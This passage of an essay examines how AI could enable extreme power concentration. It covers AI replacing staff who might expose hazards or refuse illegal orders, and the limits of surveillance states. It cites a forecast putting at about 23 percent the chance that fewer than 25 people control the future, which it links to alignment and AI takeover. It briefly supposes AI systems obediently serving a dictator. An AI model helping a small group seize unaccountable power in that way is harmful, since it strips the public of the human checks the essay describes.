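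In the earlier example, 50 people who each had a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard were almost certain to expose it. If AI replaced 45 of them and never revealed anything, the chance would fall to 41 percent. With only two people left, it would be 19 percent. This replacement could happen in an American company as easily as in a Chinese ministry. Developers could instead train AI systems to report hazards or refuse illegal orders, but only if the people in charge allow it.

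Every government still depends on people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that the Chinese Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, and that protests against lockdowns spread in 2022 despite extensive online surveillance. Truex, in *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, quotes a warning that autocracies with advanced AI "would not have such limits", but also reports the opposite view, that chatbots could undermine dictators because they are hard to censor.

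Legal checks may not replace the restraint imposed by people who can talk or refuse. Hadshar, in an interview summarised by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speeds will automatically work at AI speeds. If she is right, history may understate the danger of concentrated power, because even Stalin's government depended on such people.

### Who might end up in control?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast in Forethought's newsletter, deliberately leaves out AI takeover. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate combines guesses with a simple model, and its ranges are wide.

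The forecast assumes that someone has solved alignment, so it cannot show whether preventing concentration would make AI takeover less likely. Once superintelligence arrived, this kind of concentration would have about a 21 percent chance of happening if the chance of solving alignment were 90 percent, and an 11.5 percent chance if it were 50 percent. Better alignment should make AI takeover less likely, but it could also help a dictator, who needs AI that obeys him.

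Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of the 23 percent. The most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joining forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. Merging the Western projects might help democracies stay ahead of an autocracy, but it would also bring an elected leader and the most powerful AI developer together from the start.
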